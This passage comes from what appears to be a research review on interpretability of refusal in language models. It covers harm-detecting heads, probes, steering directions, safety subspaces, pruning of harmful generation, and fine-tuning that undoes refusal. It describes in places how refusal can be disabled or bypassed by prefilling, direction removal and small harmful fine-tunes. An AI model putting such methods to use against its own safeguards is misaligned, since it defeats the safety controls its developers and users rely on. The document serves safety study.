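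Steering shows that harm recognition affects refusal, but not how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept, and worked out how features influence one another on particular prompts. Features for specific harms fed into a general feature for harmful requests, which promoted refusal. This structure would explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories while refusal directions mostly don't.

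In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for the parts of a model that detect harm and the parts that produce refusals. The attention part of a layer contains several heads, which draw information from different earlier tokens. To find heads that respond to harm, they used pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, which makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless. A head's score is the share of its attention it gives to the harmful word minus the share it gives to the harmless one, so a head with shares of 0.30 and 0.05 scores 0.25. They identified refusal heads by how much each head pushes the activations towards those of a refusal during the reply, and did the same for neurons in the feed-forward parts.

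The heads that responded to harmful words were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the refusal heads were in later ones. When Chu and colleagues switched off up to 5 per cent of all heads, starting with those most responsive to harmful words, the refusal heads contributed less to refusal than when random heads were switched off. Switching off up to 3 per cent of the neurons had an even larger effect. Strengthening all three groups raised the average share of safe replies under one attack from 43.2 to 69.7 per cent across six models, and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.7 per cent.

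Recognition and refusal therefore seem to involve different heads, with the later ones depending on the earlier ones. But a head can attend to a dangerous word without detecting that the request is harmful. A head that responded to any striking word might also score well on these pairs.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. They found the attention heads that most helped a model resist an attack, changed the strength of those heads, and asked the model the same kind of question about harm that Zhao and colleagues had used.

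| Strength of the heads | Llama-2-7B: harmful requests flagged | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| Normal | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Five times normal | 96.2% | 44.6% |

Switching off these heads removed much of Llama's harm detection but none of Qwen's. Llama's heads must therefore help it recognise harm. If they had only promoted refusal, switching them off should have made Llama less inclined to answer "No", and it would have flagged at least as many harmful requests as before, but it flagged far fewer. Qwen's heads seem to promote refusal. Strengthening them probably pushed Qwen towards "No" even when it recognised the harm, as adding the refusal direction did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

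The same search found heads with different functions in the two models. Orgad and colleagues also found detection more closely tied to other abilities in Llama than in Qwen, although they used a newer Llama model and a larger Qwen one. A method that removes refusal but keeps detection in one model family may not work in another.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared the attention and feed-forward parts in 18 pairs of base and aligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained probes to read harmfulness from what each part adds to the activations. They also converted the activations before and after each addition into word probabilities, and measured the balance between words that begin refusals and words that begin helpful answers:

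refusal score = log(total probability of refusal words / total probability of helpful words)

If the refusal words have a total probability of 0.2 and the helpful ones 0.6, the score is log(0.2 / 0.6), or about −1.1. If a feed-forward part reverses those figures, the score becomes +1.1, so it has added 2.2. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the part's average contribution on harmless requests, because a part that raises the score equally on every request isn't responding to harm.

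In all 36 models, probes detected harm more easily from the attention parts than from the feed-forward parts, especially in the early layers. In every aligned model, the feed-forward parts contributed more to refusal, mostly near the end of the network. Altering the output of earlier attention parts changed the refusal score, and restoring the later feed-forward parts to their original output removed much of that change, so the attention parts affected refusal largely through the feed-forward parts.

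The division isn't absolute, because probes could also detect harm from the feed-forward parts at well above chance. The division is still better evidence than the separate groups of heads, because Weng and colleagues applied the same measures to the attention and feed-forward parts, whereas Chu and colleagues defined harm detection in terms of attention, so only attention heads could qualify.

Weng and colleagues also help reconcile two findings about needless refusals that appear to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B represented harmless but alarming requests as much more harmful than they were, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless cluster. Weng and colleagues found stronger harm signals in wrongly refused requests than in harmless requests that models answered. A request could easily have a stronger harm signal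 than most harmless requests and still be closer to the harmless cluster than to the harmful one.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a harm signal much longer to affect the answer. Weng and colleagues tracked the harm and refusal signals through the reasoning of six Qwen models. Probes could detect harm at every sampled point, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. The feed-forward parts added little to refusal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Their contribution jumped to a median of 16.8 at the point where the answer begins, compared with 13.9 when reasoning was off.

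So the push towards refusal doesn't seem to build up as the model reasons. If that push fails at the start of the answer, a model could recognise harm throughout its reasoning and still comply. Weng and colleagues found signs of this in some successful attacks, where recognition stayed fairly strong but the push towards refusal was weaker than for ordinary harmful requests. Other successful attacks weakened both signals.

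The refusal scores during reasoning may be low partly because they depend on words that begin a refusal, which are unlikely in the middle of a sentence about something else. A model could have reached a firm decision to refuse without "sorry" becoming any more probable as the next word. A better test would be a probe trained to predict, from the middle of the reasoning, whether the model will eventually refuse.

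*SafeDepth* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a model that can vary how much computation it uses for each token. A probe at layer 16 scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one in about 95 per cent of random pairs. Yet with the same model and prompt, changing a single later decision about the route through the model could reverse whether the final answer was safe.

*SafeDepth* also copied the layer-16 activations from a harmful request into the model's processing of a harmless one about software vulnerabilities. The model began with something like a refusal, then discussed how developers could fix the vulnerabilities. The copied activations transferred some of the refusal without changing the task.

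### Harm detection and the ability to answer

These studies mostly separate harm detection from refusal. They provide much less evidence on whether a model could keep harm detection but lose the ability to write harmful answers. A model that detects harm and answers anyway shows that detection doesn't prevent harmful generation, but the moderation team needs a model that detects harm and can't produce a harmful answer even with its refusal disabled.

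The signals that *HARC* measured during replies are the most relevant to this question, but the harmfulness signal has two possible interpretations. It might be the model recognising what it has written, or it might help produce the harmful content. *HARC* found this signal's direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, which would pick up either. At layer 27, the direction lines up with the harmfulness direction from the end of the request, before the model has written anything, which favours recognition. Researchers could test this by weakening the signal in a model that no longer refuses and measuring whether its harmful answers become less useful.

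Deng and colleagues also found "continuation heads", which promote answering. Switching these off made the attack succeed less often, but they may well help to continue any text, harmful or not. Asking a model about harm with these heads switched off would test whether detection still works without something closer to generation. For now, the pruning experiments are more direct evidence, because Orgad and colleagues measured harmful answers and harm detection in the same pruned models.

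## Tests that find safety entangled with general ability

Orgad and colleagues separated harmful generation from other abilities by cutting individual weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied how training changes a model's weights. In five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they found no set of changes that affected safety alone.

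This question matters to any developer who lets customers train a model further, because a few harmful examples in a customer's data can make the model stop refusing harmful requests. If safety had its own region in the space of possible weight changes, the developer could delete the harmful part of the customer's update and keep the useful part.

### Subspaces and projections

A subspace is a flat region that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane in three-dimensional space. Any arrow from the origin splits into a part inside the subspace, called its projection, and a part perpendicular to the subspace. For the arrow (3, 4, 2) and the plane of the first two coordinates, the parts are (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Their squared lengths are 25 and 4, so the projection has 25/29, or 86 per cent, of the arrow's squared length. Ponkshe and colleagues call this share the energy kept.

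An update is the difference between a model's weights after training and before it. Each column of a weight grid's update is an arrow, so we can project it in the same way. To find a candidate subspace for safety, the researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard method that lists the directions in a grid in order of how much of the change each accounts for. If the columns of *U* are the leading directions,

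part inside = *U* *U*ᵀ × update

part outside = update − part inside

If this subspace governed only safety, training on harmful answers should mostly change the weights inside it, and training on mathematics should mostly change them outside it. Deleting the part of a mixed update that lies inside the subspace should then remove the harmful behavior and keep the mathematical ability.

### What the projections did

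Ponkshe and colleagues trained copies of each aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. The share of the harmful updates that fell in the alignment subspace was no larger than the share of the useful ones, and both were about what a random subspace of the same size would hold.

They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and tested the resulting model. For comparison, they repeated this with directions picked at random from the same decomposition. The table gives the results when they kept half of the directions. The mathematics score is the share of problems solved, and the harmfulness score is another model's rating from 1 to 5.

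| Model | Mathematics, before → after full update | Leading half / random half | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Leading half / random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.53 |
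| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.09 |

In every model, the leading directions preserved more of both the mathematical ability and the harmfulness than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training along these directions has a large effect, whatever it teaches.

They also say that the leading directions amplify both kinds of behaviour equally, but the numbers support this less well. In Llama-2-7B, the leading half preserved 52 per cent of the increase in harmfulness and the random half 21 per cent, compared with 60 and 50 per cent for mathematics. The leading directions therefore seem to matter more for harm than for mathematics in this model, although the harmfulness rating and the mathematics accuracy score are hard to compare. The table rules out a subspace that serves only safety, but there could still be one that serves safety more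 than other things.

The next experiment was closer to the developer's problem. The researchers trained the models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. As they deleted more directions, both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell. Deleting the leading directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting random ones but reduced mathematical ability more, so the developer would do no better by targeting the alignment subspace.

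Alignment training also teaches a model to be helpful, so its update might be a poor guide to safety. To check this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained base models only on safe answers to risky questions and found the same pattern. They also found it in one small model after preference optimisation on safety data, and in another when they projected single layers. In the two models they checked, scores on a broad knowledge test barely moved and needless refusals stayed at 6 per cent or below, so the projections had not simply damaged the models.

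### Comparing the subspaces directly

A safety subspace might exist somewhere other than among the leading directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main subspaces of different updates with each other:

overlap = sum of squared cosines between their directions / number of directions in the smaller subspace

The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. Opposite directions span the same subspace, so a harmful update that exactly reversed alignment would overlap with it completely.

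All the pairs overlapped more than they would by chance. But the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. This may be partly because both started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. That explanation works less well for the models trained only on safe answers, where the useful and safety updates overlapped most even though they had different starting points.

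These experiments are mostly about refusal. The researchers left refusal working when they measured harmfulness, so their ratings don't separate a model's willingness from its ability. They didn't test whether the models could still judge or explain harm. Their results are strong evidence against filtering customers' updates in this way, but provide little evidence about whether harm detection can remain when harmful generation is removed.

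### Overlapping activations can still be separable

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations. They gave the models 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, and recorded the activations at the last token each model generated. The subspaces for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and sometimes more than the subspaces for the two harmful collections overlapped with each other. They conclude that models don't have a separate region of activation space for harm.

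A probe can still tell the prompts apart. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 2) and (2, 3), and two harmless ones produce (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the two subspaces are identical and their overlap is 1. But the second number is larger than the first for both harmful prompts and smaller for both harmless ones, so a line separates them perfectly.

This result is compatible with the finding of harmfulness directions in the previous section. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a particular model, but they reject the stronger claim that such directions form a stable, safety-only subspace that developers can edit without affecting anything else.

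### How pruning can work anyway

Pruning tests whether a behaviour depends on particular weights. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether different kinds of training push the weights in different directions. A tiny layer with two inputs and three outputs shows how the two tests can give different results. One input is 1 for harmful requests and the other is 1 for ordinary requests. The model writes an answer if outputs 1 and 2 add up to at least 2.

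| | Weight from harmful input | Weight from ordinary input |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of request produce the outputs (1, 1, 0), so the model answers both. If we set the top two weights in the harmful column to zero, harmful requests produce (0, 0, 0) and get no answer, while ordinary requests still produce (1, 1, 0) and are answered as before.

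Suppose we train the intact layer instead. Training on harmful answers adds 0.1 to those two weights, and training on ordinary answers adds 0.1 to the two beside them. Both updates point along (1, 1, 0), so they span the same subspace and have an overlap of 1, compared with 1/3 for random lines in three dimensions. If we train on a mixture and delete that direction from the update, we lose everything the layer learned from both kinds of answer.

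A probe's result also depends on where in the model it reads the activations. This layer's two inputs distinguish harmful from ordinary requests perfectly, but its output is identical for both. A probe would therefore succeed before the layer and fail after it, with the same weights and requests.

The example is much tidier than a real model, where the same inputs are active for many kinds of request. But it shows that a successful cut and a failed projection don't contradict each other. It also shows that the result can depend on which side of a grid researchers examine. The projection formula that Ponkshe and colleagues use compares the outputs that updates affect, and both updates here affect the same outputs. Comparing the inputs that the updates respond to would give the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).

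Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, did compare the input side and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models to refuse using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them, limited here to eight directions per grid of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 18.3 to 0.45 per cent, while accuracy on a knowledge test fell only from 54.5 to 53.5 per cent. Ordinary training on the same refusals stopped nearly all the attacks but reduced knowledge accuracy to 9.3 per cent.

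Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the angle between the safety update and the original weights. The largest cosines between the leading directions of the two were usually below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with ordinary training. LoRA updates for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights and reduced general performance more. However, the comparison covered only eight leading directions of the original weights, out of thousands, and didn't test whether safety updates differ from useful ones, as Ponkshe and colleagues did. A safety update can avoid the directions a model already uses most and still share a subspace with what the model learns next.

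Li and colleagues found entanglement between safety and general ability in smaller parts of models. They examined individual weights as well as neurons, which they define as whole rows or columns of a grid of weights. They used ten collections of text to find ten sets of safety neurons, whose overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was between 0.48 and 0.62. After they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary tasks, the index fell to between 0.14 and 0.19. It could fall only if the neurons common to all ten sets, the most consistent part of the "safety region", were especially likely to matter for ordinary tasks.

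The pruning study has the same pattern, since most of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers in Llama were also on the protected list. Orgad and colleagues could still remove harmful generation fairly cleanly because they needed to prune only the small remainder. They found no similar remainder when they tried to remove factual recall, or harm detection in Llama. So most of the weights that support a harmful answer can be entangled with general ability even if a few necessary ones are not.

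### Do harmfulness probes detect harm?

The case for separate harm detection also relies on probes, which may be detecting something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes correctly classified nearly all new requests from the same collections as the training examples. But probes trained on one collection of harmful requests caught between 0.4 and 43.4 per cent of those in another, AdvBench.

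A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95 per cent on the original collections, so the probes could have reached their high scores from wording alone. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a weapon, for example, might become one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the probes classified correctly.

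| Model | Original, harmful | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe misclassified about 79 per cent of the harmless versions as harmful, but classified nearly all of them correctly once the wording changed. It had mostly learned the phrasing of AdvBench's requests. The probes were also sensitive to alarming words and flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless but alarming requests in the XSTest test set.

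The training data made these shortcuts easy because the harmful requests came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, and the two differed in style as well as harmfulness. The results show that a high score on such data doesn't establish that the probe detects harmfulness, but they don't rule out that the activations represent it. A badly placed cutoff may also cause some of the failures on new collections, even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

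Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models were right 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time, so the researchers conclude that models understand harm and that the probes fail to detect this understanding. This is plausible, but they reported answers only for the original requests, where phrasing and alarming words are also good clues. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have given the models the same test that the probes failed.

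### A probe that works on an untrained model

In an exploratory study of Olmo 3, Maruyama and Pace extracted harmfulness directions from 39 saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, from the start of training to the finished assistant. They used seven categories of harmful requests and a separate collection of harmless ones. They scored each direction by its AUC, the share of random harmful–harmless pairs that it ranks correctly.

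The AUC was about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. An untrained model can't understand harm, but it turns different words into different lists of numbers, and a probe can use those differences. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test requests to remove shared vocabulary, the early scores in some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores for violence and privacy were still close to 1 before any training, so the rewording must have left some other clue in place.

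With the rewritten requests from Wang and colleagues, which keep the sentence structure but remove the harm, the untrained model scored close to chance and scores generally rose with training, as we would expect if the model was gradually learning something about harm. The study covers one model and the researchers present it as exploratory, but one example is enough to support its main warning that a probe score of 0.9 on a trained model is not evidence of understanding if a probe scores just as high on an untrained one.

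Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk. Part of this difference could come from the vocabulary of each category, since Maruyama and Pace saw some of the same kind of structure before training began. This also weakens the previous section's argument that the differences might reflect how models understand different harms.

### Better-controlled probes

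More recent studies suggest that probes detect more than wording, though not always harm itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where both safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words. The probes reached an AUC between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text. On a different set of requests, OR-Bench, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier to 0.640. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A moderation team using such a probe would have to check many of its decisions by hand.

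*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms lowered the AUC by only 0.7 percentage points on 820 prompts, which makes it less likely that the result simply depended on particular words. But in one of its tests, a classifier using only prompt length had an AUC of 0.995, so other shortcuts remained possible.

Training on more varied data also helps. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on several collections and tested them on one they had left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, was 0.81, and it rose to 0.91 when they also instructed the model to classify the request as malicious or benign.

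Asking the model to sort requests into classes labelled "A" and "B" worked almost as well as using the real labels. Averaged over nine collections, the gain in Llama was 3.6 points with the meaningless labels and 3.8 with the real ones. The instruction therefore seems to help by making the model prepare a classification, not by telling it to look for malice. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures true harmfulness.

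### What steering adds

Steering experiments address these doubts. When Zhao and colleagues added their harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the model changed its answer about whether the request could cause harm. If the direction had only reflected a style of phrasing that the model ignored, adding it should not have changed the answer.

This shows that the model uses some information in the direction, but that information may not be harmfulness. If the model's judgments of harm depend partly on alarming words, adding a signal that such words are present could also change its answer. The direction can also mix several signals, so the part that changes the model's answer might represent harm while a probe using the same direction gets most of its accuracy from phrasing.

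Maruyama and Pace found that directions from the earliest copies of Olmo 3 separated the original requests well but couldn't reliably control refusal in the finished model, while directions from later in training could. This doesn't necessarily show that steering filters out directions based only on words, because training also changes how a model represents everything else. A direction from an early copy might fail in the finished model even if it represented harm perfectly in the early copy.

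*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a similar mismatch within a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The model's refusal direction separated requests best, but steering with it had brittle effects. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly, although strong steering also damaged the model's general ability. How well a direction classifies requests therefore poorly predicts how the model uses it.

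Researchers could test the reply more directly by extracting one direction from pairs of requests that share their structure and differ only in whether they are harmful, and another from harmless requests with and without alarming words. If only the first direction changed the model's answers about harm, a keyword signal would be a much less likely explanation. If both did, the model's own judgement would depend partly on keywords, and better probes wouldn't fix that.

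## When the separation appears and whether it lasts

Most of the cuts described so far were in finished aligned models. If alignment training separates harmful generation from ordinary ability, the same cuts should work less well in base models. Orgad and colleagues tested this by repeating their search on base and aligned versions of several models, and on saved copies of Olmo 3 from successive stages of its training.

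### The trade-off curve

For each model, the researchers tried cuts of many sizes and measured the StrongREJECT score under prefilling and the accuracy on trivia after each one. Plotting one score against the other gives a trade-off curve. If harmful answers and trivia depend on the same weights, the scores fall together and the curve is close to a straight line. If they depend on different weights, harmfulness drops steeply at first while trivia accuracy barely changes, so the curve bends.

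To compare models, the researchers set a limit on how much trivia accuracy a cut may cost and looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness within that limit. Here is an invented model:

| Cut | Trivia accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Small | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Large | 0.55 | 0.03 |

With a limit of 0.05, the medium cut is the best one allowed, and it removes (0.60 − 0.06) / 0.60, or 90 per cent, of the harmfulness. A limit of 0.20 also allows the large cut, which removes 95 per cent.

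These figures are optimistic because they come from the same 100 AdvBench requests that the researchers used to choose their settings. The failures are more informative than the successes, because if no cut works on these requests, one is unlikely to work on new ones.

### Base models against aligned models

The table shows the best results with a limit of 0.05. The refusal rates are also from prefilled replies and include warnings as well as outright refusals.

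| Model | Harmfulness removed, base | Harmfulness removed, aligned | Refusal in base, intact → cut | Refusal in aligned, intact → cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% | 19% → 25% | 35% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% | 48% → 79% | 87% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% | 40% → 96% | 87% → 88% |

Llama fits the hypothesis well, but the Qwen models don't, because harmful generation was almost as easy to remove from them before alignment training as after it. Orgad and colleagues point out that the Qwen base models already refuse many requests, and suggest that the models' pre-training data contained examples of aligned behaviour.

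That may be right, but it weakens the case that alignment training causes the separation. A base model is a useful comparison only if it hasn't had alignment training, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how much these models had. The reasoning could also become circular, because if we treat every base model that shows the separation as already partly aligned, no base model can count against the hypothesis.

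We would need some independent sign of how much alignment a base model has absorbed, and its refusal rate doesn't seem to be one. After midtraining, Olmo 3 refused or gave a warning in 45 per cent of its replies, a rate between those of the two Qwen base models, yet the best cut within the same limit removed only 46.4 per cent of Olmo's harmfulness. After the cut, refusal rose sharply in both Qwen models but fell to 13 per cent in Olmo.

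Across all the models, larger reductions in harmfulness were correlated with larger increases in refusal (0.66). Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, since StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of zero. We therefore can't use the correlation to determine whether learning to refuse reorganises a model's weights or whether some cuts just make a model refuse more.

Repeating the test on the Qwen base models with refusal disabled would help explain the reduction, but the researchers did this only for aligned models. If the reduction shrank to something like the Llama base model's 47.5 per cent, most of the apparent separation in Qwen would be extra refusal, and the hypothesis could still be true. If it stayed above 90 per cent, a deeper separation would exist before the official alignment stage.

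### Does size matter?

The two Qwen base models are also larger than the Llama one, so size could explain the difference. Orgad and colleagues compared aligned Qwen models of four sizes under prefilling. They could not separate harmful generation from utility in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could in the 7-billion model, but it lost significant utility. The 14- and 32-billion models gave the best trade-offs.

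Size can't be the whole explanation, since harmful generation was easy to remove from the aligned Llama model, which has only 8 billion weights. The trend also doesn't clearly continue above 14 billion weights. With refusal disabled and a limit of 0.05, the best cut removed 95.2 per cent of harmfulness in Qwen-14B and 90.8 per cent in Qwen-32B, but the larger model kept much more of its ability on new requests. Running the same search on the smaller Qwen base models would show how much of the separation comes from size and how much from alignment.

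Orgad and colleagues also see a drawback in the trend. If larger models rely more on shared weights for different kinds of harm, changing one harmful ability is more likely to change the others.

### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 copies allow a closer comparison because they come from one model with 7 billion weights and a documented history. This table uses a limit of 0.10.

| Last stage completed | Harmfulness removed, refusal working | Harmfulness removed, refusal disabled | Refusal, intact → cut |
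|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 47.1% | not tested | 33% → 8% |
| Midtraining | 54.7% | not tested | 45% → 13% |
| Long documents | 77.6% | not tested | 50% → 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 46% → 96% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% | 79% → 99% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% | 87% → 98% |

The first big improvement came with training on long documents, before post-training began. At that point the cut also stopped reducing refusal. So in Olmo, as in Qwen, some of the separation seems to appear before the alignment stage.

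After supervised fine-tuning, the cut seemed effective while refusal was working, but with refusal disabled it removed only 38.5 per cent of harmfulness. Most of its effect had come from making the model refuse more. After preference optimisation, disabling refusal made little difference to the cut's effect. Reinforcement learning changed little, which Orgad and colleagues think makes sense because that stage gave the model no further training in refusal.

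One proposal is that the separation develops in two stages. Alignment training first installs a refusal gate, and removing weights can strengthen this gate without much affecting the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Further training then reorganises the model more deeply, so that harmful answers depend on a small set of weights that ordinary tasks don't need.

The size of the second step depends on how much utility we are willing to lose. Olmo's trivia accuracy after preference optimisation was only 0.44, so a loss of 0.10 is 23 per cent of it. In the first version of the study, the researchers set the limits as shares of each model's original accuracy, with these results when refusal was disabled:

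| Model | Harmfulness removed, losing at most a tenth of trivia accuracy | Losing at most a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 29.2% | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3, preference optimisation | 36.6% | 94.0% |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | 29.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95.2% | 97.3% |

With the stricter limit, the jump after supervised fine-tuning almost disappears. The finished Olmo model can lose most of its harmful generation, but with greater side effects than in Llama or Qwen.

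Mistral-7B-Instruct learned to follow instructions without any explicit safety training. With a limit of 0.05, the best cut removed 65.5 per cent of its harmfulness while refusal was working, compared with 18.3 per cent in its base model. With refusal disabled, the figure fell to 12.2 per cent. Olmo showed the same pattern after supervised fine-tuning, with little separation once refusal was disabled. The Mistral result also adds to the doubt about Si and colleagues' pruning results, because they worked mainly on Mistral models and never disabled refusal.

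### The missing experiment

Olmo changed during preference optimisation, but this doesn't show that preference optimisation caused the change. By then the model had also been trained on new data and for longer. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause would take a more controlled study.

The method used to find the weights could also contribute, because each model wrote its own harmful answers for the scoring. If preference optimisation made Olmo's style more uniform, the weights behind its answers might have become easier to find even if its abilities were not reorganised.

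A controlled experiment could start from the copy of Olmo saved after supervised fine-tuning and train three new copies:

- The first would get preference optimisation on the full data.
- The second would get the same, with every pair of replies about safety removed.
- The third would get more supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, for the same number of steps.

Researchers would then score the weights of all three copies on the same set of harmful answers and test the copies with refusal disabled. If the second copy separated as well as the first, safety data would be unnecessary for the separation. If the third copy separated as well, the cause would be the data or the extra training rather than the method. If only the first copy separated, the two-stage account would have much stronger support.

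Maruyama and Pace give a small reason to doubt that one reorganisation explains everything. In the same family of Olmo models, harmfulness directions changed sharply between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, then stayed similar through preference optimisation and the final model. This change in how the model represented harmful requests came one stage before the jump in the pruning results, so preference optimisation may mainly have changed how the model produces harmful answers. But they report only one layer, and the directions for all kinds of harm moved together, which suggests a general shift in the model's activations rather than one specific to harm.

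### Does the cut survive more training?

A cut is less useful if further training undoes it. Orgad and colleagues first trained intact and cut models on general, harmless instructions, which can still weaken refusal. After this training, the intact Llama scored 0.30 for harmfulness and the cut Llama scored 0.04. The difference was smaller in Qwen-14B, at 0.20 and 0.08, and smallest in Qwen-32B. The cut therefore lasted through ordinary training, although the models could still refuse in this test, which may account for part of the difference.

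Training on harmful examples was a more severe test, and just 30 of them partly restored harmful generation in the cut models. The researchers had Command A rate how useful each reply would be to someone with bad intentions, on a scale from 1 to 10. They prefilled the start of each reply and told Command A to count only what the model had added. After the same training, the intact models had a median rating of 9, while the cut models had many more replies rated between 1 and 4.

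The weaker replies often looked like harmful answers but had little substance. When the researchers asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the intact Llama model described a set of features, while the cut one gave only a name and a single sentence. StrongREJECT still scored the two replies similarly, at 0.95 and 0.81. When asked for a poem in praise of a genocide, the cut model condemned the genocide instead, but still scored higher than the intact model, 0.47 against 0.36. Scores on retrained models therefore probably overstate how much ability came back.

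Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, hate speech and invasions of privacy from scratch, and the test used different requests, so the retrained models' knowledge of those subjects must have survived the cut. This fits the earlier finding that cut models could still explain why requests were harmful. The cut seems to have damaged the models' ability to turn their knowledge into an answer, and a little training repaired or bypassed some of that damage.

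However, some of the recovery may be a loss of refusal rather than repair, because training on harmful answers also teaches a model to stop refusing. Before any retraining, the cut Llama model already scored 0.35 on these kinds of request when its refusal was disabled and its replies were prefilled, so that score is the fair baseline. It would also help to test the model after 300 or 3,000 examples. If its replies stayed vague, the cut would have removed something hard to relearn, whereas replies that soon matched the intact model's would mean the cut was only a temporary obstacle.

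Either way, the cut offers limited protection for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can train them. The risk is lower for a moderation team that keeps its model on its own servers.

### Does harm judgement survive?

Further training can greatly change whether a model refuses while barely changing its internal signal of harm. Zhao and colleagues found this when they trained models to accept harmful requests and measured the signal in the activations at the end of the request. Their detector, Latent Guard, therefore kept working on models that no longer refused.

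In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale. They trained probes on eight aligned models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions that had been further trained on harmless data. Reusing the original probes tests whether the signal of harm is still in the same place, whereas training a new probe for each version would only have shown that some signal remained.

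They measured how well each probe kept its separation:

separation = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

retention = separation after training / separation before

In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests answered had risen by at least 10 percentage points. The most compliant version answered 91.7 per cent of them. Yet retention at the last token of the request was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, and it didn't fall as compliance rose.

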